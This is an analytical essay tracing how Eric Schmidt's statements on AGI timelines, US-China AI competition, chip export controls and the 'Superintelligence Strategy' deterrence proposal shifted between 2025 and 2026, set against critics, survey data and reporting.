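Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown centre, made the most direct objection in a reply to the op-ed and to a similar one by Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. They agreed that America leans too heavily on large language models and that China is ahead in spreading the use of AI. But they said China "has by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. China funds large language models, brain-inspired AI, systems that link brains to computers, and embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world.

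Embodied AI complicates Schmidt and Xu's contrast between applying today's AI and pursuing AGI. Several leading Chinese scientists think it is the most likely route to an early form of AGI, because a machine working in the world never runs out of data, can learn by itself and can share what it learns with other machines. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both argue that true AGI must be embodied. If they are right, a factory full of robots is both an application of today's AI and an experiment in building AGI, and the humanoid robots at the Shanghai conference could be examples of either.

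The CSET reply shows that China is pursuing AGI by several routes, but not that the effort is large, since scientists' opinions and a list of research programmes reveal little about budgets. The op-ed holds up well on money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. "Cares less" is a reasonable description of the Chinese government's published priorities, but for Chinese companies it is safer to say that they spend less.

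### Choice or constraint

Chinese companies may spend less on AGI because they don't want it or because they can't afford it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Applying AI suits China's strong industrial base, plentiful data from particular sectors and many mid-level engineers. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, attributes the focus on applications to both industry's constraints and Beijing's policy, and Schmidt later pointed to the constraints.

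Some of the evidence suggests that Beijing chose its approach rather than being forced into it by US chip controls. It took the same approach to the internet with its Internet+ programme in 2015, seven years before Washington imposed broad controls, so the controls can't have created the preference. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing made companies seek approval to buy them, and apparently none had been sold as of spring 2026, according to Graylin in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. A government desperate to reach AGI first would probably have taken the chips. But it might also have refused them for the sake of reaching AGI later, if it thought that buying American now would hold back its own chip industry, and Graylin reports that Beijing has pushed leading laboratories to adapt their models to domestic chips.

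The state's preference is probably longstanding and real, and scarcity probably explains much of what the companies do. If Chinese laboratories concentrate on cheap, efficient, practical models because they lack chips, their behaviour doesn't show that they think AGI is a bad bet, and a country with plenty of chips and capital can't take it as a reason to use them differently. Some of the practicality that Schmidt admired in 2025 may be a side effect of the chip restrictions he had promoted for years. The shortage may also ease, and Chinese companies might then start to look more like American ones.

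### Benefits and public support

Others soon took up the op-ed's case for using existing AI. Two analysts argued in *Foreign Policy* that the United States should invest in adoption at least as much as in AGI (Semafor, *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say*, 2025). Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has passed 100 million daily users, that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed 700 million downloads, and that China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots.

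These impressive numbers don't quite measure what the op-ed was about. Downloads aren't the same as users, many industrial robots contain little of what people now call AI, and 100 million people are about 7% of China's population. Surveys of ordinary use show a much smaller gap. The China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. Earlier that year, the Pew Research Center found that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The questions differ, and neither figure covers use by businesses, where China's lead may be larger. But consumer use looked roughly level in the two countries when Schmidt and Xu were writing.

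Attitudes toward AI do differ between the two countries. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites an Ipsos poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% of Americans. Ipsos polls online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

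Schmidt and Xu attributed Chinese optimism to people seeing AI at work, but most of the gap between Chinese and American opinion predates both China's drive to apply AI and the height of Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for AGI. When Ipsos asked the same question in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT and more than two years before the AI+ initiative, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans agreed. Pew's surveys do show American unease growing. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following August, and it was still 50% in 2025. But the jump came just as millions of Americans were trying a useful AI product for the first time, which is roughly the experience that the op-ed expected to win them over.

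Fear of losing jobs may have more to do with Americans' wariness of AI. Graylin cites World Bank data showing that AI could affect over 60% of the American workforce, the highest share anywhere, compared with about 40% in China. Better applications might not reassure people who fear that AI will replace them.

Graylin writes that small Qwen models that can run on an iPhone now perform about as well as the best models of a year earlier, and that the latest Chinese models cost around a tenth as much to use as leading American ones. This supports his argument for adoption, but it also shows that today's cheap tools were recently expensive frontier projects. A software company that had settled for refining GPT-5 in August 2025 would have missed the twelvefold rise in time horizons that followed.

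This reply has less force against Schmidt and Xu, who expected frontier work to continue, than against people who would abandon it. A country can also benefit from frontier work without doing it. It can wait for capable models to become cheap, and it can use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. That is evidence of skill, but it doesn't show how much any particular Chinese model depends on an American one. The more Chinese models depend on American ones, the less China's experience shows about what would happen if the country at the frontier slowed down.

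Where America lags in using AI, the cause is sometimes slow government approval rather than a preoccupation with AGI. Graylin notes that the Pentagon can take more than 12 months to certify a model for its secure networks, and that planners of recent American operations against Iran reportedly used a version of Claude that was 20 months old, although better models existed. Approval would have taken just as long if Silicon Valley had focused less on superintelligence.

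## Did Schmidt change his mind?

The case that he did comes mainly from Henry Farrell's newsletter, Programmable Mutter. In January 2025 Farrell told Ed Luce of the *Financial Times* that Schmidt had done more than anyone else to shape a "New Washington Consensus" between Silicon Valley and national security officials. Farrell boiled it down to four claims:

- competition between the United States and China is everything;
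- AGI is right around the corner;
- whoever gets to AGI first is likely to win;
- America's big advantage is its chokehold over the chips needed to train powerful AI.

The claims support one another. Denying China chips reduces American companies' sales and sours relations with Beijing, which makes sense if it gets the United States to AGI first. Farrell thought self-improvement mattered most to the bet, because an AI that could improve itself and speed up the rest of science would make those losses trivial. On the day the op-ed came out, he wrote that the consensus was "visibly crumbling away". If AGI was a bad bet, much of the reason for the policy was gone, and Schmidt seemed to be coming to that conclusion.

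Lichtenberg's *Fortune* article attributed the claim of a "significant about-face" to Farrell, so it isn't a second opinion. Farrell was sceptical that AGI was near, and he based his account of the consensus on informal conversations in Washington. Graham Webster's interviews for *Wired* later supported that account. Several former Biden officials told him that the fear of China reaching self-improving AI first had helped to drive the chip controls. But this is evidence about what a group believed, and Schmidt's own statements match some of the four claims much better than others.

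### Which of the four claims did he hold?

Competition with China was Schmidt's main subject for years, but he never argued for competition alone. In his 2022 essay, he supported continued trade and joint science with China outside military technology, and in Shanghai in July 2025 he called for negotiations on dangerous AI.

The clearest change in Schmidt's recorded views concerns AGI. In April 2025 he expected it within three to five years, though he spoke with some irony about San Francisco. In August he and Xu wrote that nobody knew when AGI would come and that there was no clear scientific path to intelligence beyond the human level.

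"Superintelligence Strategy" had already disagreed with the consensus on the third claim five months before the op-ed. Schmidt and his co-authors agreed that sole control of superintelligence would bring dominance, but not that America should pursue it. Farrell compared the op-ed with Schmidt's enthusiastic *Wall Street Journal* essay, which makes the contrast look sharp. It looks much less sharp once the March paper, which Farrell did not discuss, is taken into account.

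Schmidt had promoted the chip controls at issue in the fourth claim, and the March paper still argued for preserving the West's advantage in hardware. He did not say he had lost confidence in the controls until 2026. So Farrell was right that Schmidt had changed his mind about AGI timelines, but he was late in saying so about the race for monopoly and early in saying so about chips.

### Adding a second race

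In September 2025, a month after the op-ed, Schmidt spoke at the All-In Summit, a technology podcast's conference. *‘Don’t screw it up’* (Buntz, 2025) quotes him as saying "I want America to win" and describing China's "996" culture, working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, as the competition. Schmidt said he had thought the two countries were competing as peers in AI, but had found that China's approach differed more than he expected and that it was applying AI to everything. "We better also be competing with the Chinese in day-to-day stuff," he said, naming consumer apps and robots. He thought Shanghai's robotics companies were trying to repeat China's success with electric cars.

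By saying "also", Schmidt was adding a contest without calling off the existing one. In the same interview he called AI underhyped, as he had in April, and said China was not pursuing "crazy AGI strategies" because it had too little hardware and its capital markets were too shallow. Neither reason suggests that pursuing AGI is a mistake. The op-ed had presented China's practicality as an example to follow, but a month later he attributed it partly to a shortage of chips and money.

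Schmidt discussed both contests in *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, an essay he wrote alone for TIME in December 2025. He wrote that American laboratories led the push towards AGI, which "could shift the global balance of power", while China was betting on adoption, with a target of 90% integration of AI across key sectors by 2030. He cited an Edelman poll in which 60% of Chinese employees used AI at least weekly, compared with 37% of American workers. He also described a third contest, between open and closed models, in which he thought America had given up a position it used to hold.

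Schmidt wanted America to compete on all of these at once. He thought it should find more electricity for data centres, train workers to use AI, get powerful models to small businesses and win back the lead in open models. The greatest risk, he wrote, was "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era", which implies that the frontier is worth winning. He was making the same argument under his own name four months after the op-ed, which answers the objection that its emphasis on adoption might have been Xu's.

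By March 2026 he sounded more as he had the previous spring. At the Abundance Summit, a gathering of technology optimists, he described a company that switches on an AI research agent and soon has perhaps a million of them, limited only by electricity (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He said people in San Francisco expected this to produce superintelligence within two to three years. He was more careful himself, saying that recursive self-improvement was "not happening yet" and that people could easily convince themselves that completely human-like agents were a year or two away when "we don't have the science for that yet".

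That much agrees with the op-ed, but the op-ed had also relayed a worry that the gains from scaling might taper off, and Schmidt had since moved away from it. He said he kept asking friends when the curve would flatten, and "we've not seen it yet". He also said that no government or company could stop or control what was coming, even though he had co-written a plan for states to do exactly that.

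He has a financial stake in both contests. His family office reportedly invested in more than a dozen AI start-ups between 2019 and 2025, and its portfolio includes Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2026). An October 2026 Fortune headline put his Anthropic windfall at $20 billion. He has also started a data centre company, so he has a direct interest in the power supply he asked for in December. But self-interest doesn't explain the op-ed very well, since the op-ed criticised the kind of spending that made his Anthropic stake so valuable.

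### How far behind is China?

Since May 2026 Schmidt has repeatedly said that China is about six months behind the United States. He said so that month at SCSP's AI+ Expo, adding that six months was "a nanosecond" in his world, according to Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, a machine-made transcript of the talk. On 22 May he spoke with the economist Alan Blinder at Princeton, whose economic policy centre listed the event (GCEPS, 2026). ZN.UA's Ukrainian report of that conversation, *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»*, has the half-year gap in its headline. In October he gave the same figure in San Francisco.

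His account of how the gap changed is less consistent. In November 2024, Mao and Patel (2024) reported in the *Harvard Crimson* that he thought America was falling behind China, though about a year earlier he had said America was ahead. In a Bloomberg interview about his new book, apparently from the same period, he said he had been wrong to believe China was two to two and a half years behind. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* quotes him as saying that new Chinese models had caught up or were "very close behind". Yet in May 2026 he recalled that only a year earlier he had thought China was one to two years behind.

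Either China caught up, slipped back and caught up again, or Schmidt was reacting to whichever Chinese model had just come out. The second seems more likely, because both times he declared the gap nearly closed, he pointed to recent releases: Alibaba's Qwen and another Chinese model in the Bloomberg interview, and DeepSeek V4 in May 2026.

Other people give similar figures. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He is informed but not entirely independent, because he was sharing a stage with the head of SCSP and Farrell had named him as a believer in the consensus.

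Selina Xu gave a more qualified answer in a May 2026 interview posted on Dailymotion. Her interviewer said Stanford's 2026 AI Index had found that the performance gap between the two countries' language models had essentially closed. Xu put the gap at under six months "if you trust the benchmark reporting", but did not accept that the two countries were level, because Chinese models, though much cheaper, were weaker at coding and at acting as agents. Six months is therefore a reasonable summary of informed opinion, but these judgements probably rely on many of the same published scores.

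Whether a six-month lag is a nanosecond depends on how fast the leader is improving. By late 2026, METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If Chinese models followed the same curve six months behind, American models could handle tasks about three times as long. At the slower pace METR measured before 2025, when horizons doubled about every 210 days, a one-year lag would have produced about the same ratio. China could therefore cut its lag from a year to six months and still be about as far behind in ability.

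Schmidt once treated a six-month lead as potentially decisive. Fortune (2025) reported that in his keynote at the June 2025 expo, he imagined a fast-moving AI competitor about six months behind the United States to show how the race could end in disaster. Recursive self-improvement is the reason such a short lead could matter so much. "Superintelligence Strategy" gives an example in which AI researchers fit a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, a rival six months behind would be behind by five years of ordinary progress. By 2026, Schmidt estimated that the real gap was about six months, the same as in his hypothetical.

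### Chips, open models and "not an enemy"

Schmidt's plainest change of position on policy came in his May 2026 talk. He said the effort to keep advanced chips from China looked as if it had worked but was "largely beginning to not work". Chinese engineers were building systems close to the best American ones on Huawei's slower Ascend chips and using new software to get around the delays. He did not renounce the controls, and a policy can buy time even if it later stops working. But Farrell's fourth claim depends on the controls staying effective until America reaches AGI.

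Schmidt was pleased that America had real competitors. He disliked China's drive to spread its open-weight models around the world, because nobody could control them, least of all the US government. He said the police or the military know whom to call about a large proprietary American model, but someone who added dangerous abilities to a copy of DeepSeek V4 might escape notice, and a lone terrorist could do great damage. He also expected most of the world's models to be Chinese because they were cheap, and he worried about the values built into them.

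Part of this talk went viral in China on 25 June, which has caused some confusion about when Schmidt gave it. ITHome's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), about his criticism of Chinese open-source AI, correctly dated the talk to May 2026 but called the event SCSP's second expo. It was the third, held from 7 to 9 May, according to Events DC's *AI Expo for National Competitiveness*. ITHome was probably also wrong to call Schmidt a former chair of SCSP, since SCSP's website listed him as chair in December 2025 and the announcer at the expo introduced him as chair. It is unclear whether he has remained chair since.

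Schmidt made his friendliest recent remarks about China at the Masters of Scale Summit in San Francisco on 22 October 2026. According to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月* (2026), a short item whose headline puts the US-China AI gap at just six months, he said that competition in AI was not zero-sum, that China was not America's enemy and that the two should talk and cooperate. He also credited China with cheaper models and faster deployment. The item is a paraphrase in a state-owned newspaper, so it may not reflect his exact wording. The position would not be new, since he had asked for talks with Beijing in 2022 and again in Shanghai.

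The table sets these statements beside the earlier ones. A dash means that the reported remarks do not settle the point.

| Date and occasion | How near is AGI? | What counts as winning? | What to do about China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, "Superintelligence Strategy" | No date; watch for specific dangerous abilities | No state gains a monopoly on superintelligence; adoption also decides national strength | Deter a bid for dominance; keep the lead in hardware |
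| April 2025, talk in Washington | Three to five years | – | – |
| July 2025, Shanghai | – | – | Negotiate over AI that controls weapons, copies itself or learns on its own |
| August 2025, op-ed with Xu | Uncertain; no clear path past human intelligence | Using today's AI widely while the frontier advances | Learn from its focus on applications |
| September 2025, All-In Summit (Buntz) | No date, but AI is underhyped | Everyday products and robots as well as AGI | Outcompete it |
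| December 2025, essay in TIME | No date; AGI could shift the balance of power | Leading in both frontier AI and adoption | Compete on all fronts, including open models |
| March 2026, Abundance Summit (The Singju Post) | Self-improvement "not happening yet"; San Francisco expects superintelligence in two to three years | – | Race without giving up American values |
| May 2026, SCSP expo (Sozai) | – | Sustained innovation, with AI and automation in defence | Seek agreed limits; chip controls are losing their effect |
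| October 2026, Masters of Scale (China Daily) | – | Low cost and fast deployment count in China's favour | Talk and cooperate; it is not an enemy |

Schmidt's opinions in the first column vary considerably. In the second, he gives adoption more weight from August 2025 onwards but still considers the frontier important. In the third, he talks about both rivalry and negotiation throughout. His audience seems to affect which he stresses, since the warmest entries come from Shanghai and a Chinese newspaper.

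### Can the paper and the op-ed both be right?

The two texts are mostly compatible. "Superintelligence Strategy" is about what governments should do in case someone comes close to superintelligence, while the op-ed is about what companies should do with the AI they already have. The paper's central recommendations depend more on how bad the outcome would be than on when it might come, so a person can doubt that superintelligence is near and still support them. Both texts also object to an all-out American race to build superhuman AI, though for different reasons.

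The spring 2025 forecasts are much harder to reconcile with the op-ed than the paper is, because someone who expects AGI in three to five years should not find it strange that companies are obsessed with it.

The two texts are still somewhat at odds. The paper recommends many expensive precautions: inspections, tracked chips, data centres far from cities and a detailed ladder of threats between nuclear powers. A government might reasonably put these off if science has no clear path to superhuman AI. The op-ed also uses the fear of falling behind China to spur American companies, while the paper aims to keep that fear from driving both countries into a race.

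The different co-authors may explain some of this. Hendrycks works on catastrophic risk and Xu on China. In her May 2026 interview, Xu said the best sign of who was ahead would be which economy first saw real productivity gains, and which could enjoy the fruits of AI "without their societies breaking down". Schmidt's solo talks that spring focused far more on large numbers of AI researchers, drones and gigawatts. He clearly shares her view of adoption, but he seems less inclined than she is to focus on it to the exclusion of superintelligence.

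### What happens to MAIM if China isn't racing?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction requires only one state that might bid for dominance and a rival frightened enough to sabotage it. If only America is pursuing superintelligence, then China is deterring America. The March paper's tree of outcomes already fit this case, since it began with an American project and covered China's possible responses.

China's lack of interest in AGI, which sounds reassuring in the op-ed, could undermine MAIM in another way. A government that thinks of AI as a new steam engine may not believe that an American system could start improving itself and yield a decisive weapon. If Beijing does not believe this, it has no reason to risk a war by attacking a data centre, and the deterrent that the paper relies on fails. The American project would then go ahead unopposed, with the same danger of losing control of it.

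Schmidt no longer sounds sure that China lacks interest in AGI. At the May 2026 expo he said China was committed to leading in AI and was "not going to stop". He estimated that a gigawatt of data centres costs about $50 billion, or half a trillion for ten, and he now thought cash limited AI more than energy did. Few countries could raise that much. "The Chinese could certainly do it," he said. "I don't know if they're doing it." Eight months earlier he had given shallow capital markets as a reason why China was not pursuing AGI. But a state that can direct banks and companies to invest may not need deep capital markets.

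MAIM is also poorly suited to the open-weight models that worried him in that talk. Sabotage works on a training run or a building, but not on a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The only part of the March strategy that applies to these models is keeping dangerous weights from becoming public.

The moderator, Thom Shanker, asked Schmidt what happens to deterrence and stability when neither side can count the other's AI. Schmidt answered by talking about robots, prediction and the battlefield data held in Ukraine. Later he returned to the subject, supposing that there might soon be about ten very powerful models in the world, and asked whether their owners could agree on limits. He feared that one side would cheat to get ahead, as members of the oil cartel OPEC do, and said that countries did not yet have the language to deal with this. In "Superintelligence Strategy",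 the threat of sabotage is meant to deal with such cheating. Fourteen months later, he left sabotage out and hoped for an agreement among many parties, beginning with the Trump administration's interest in talks.
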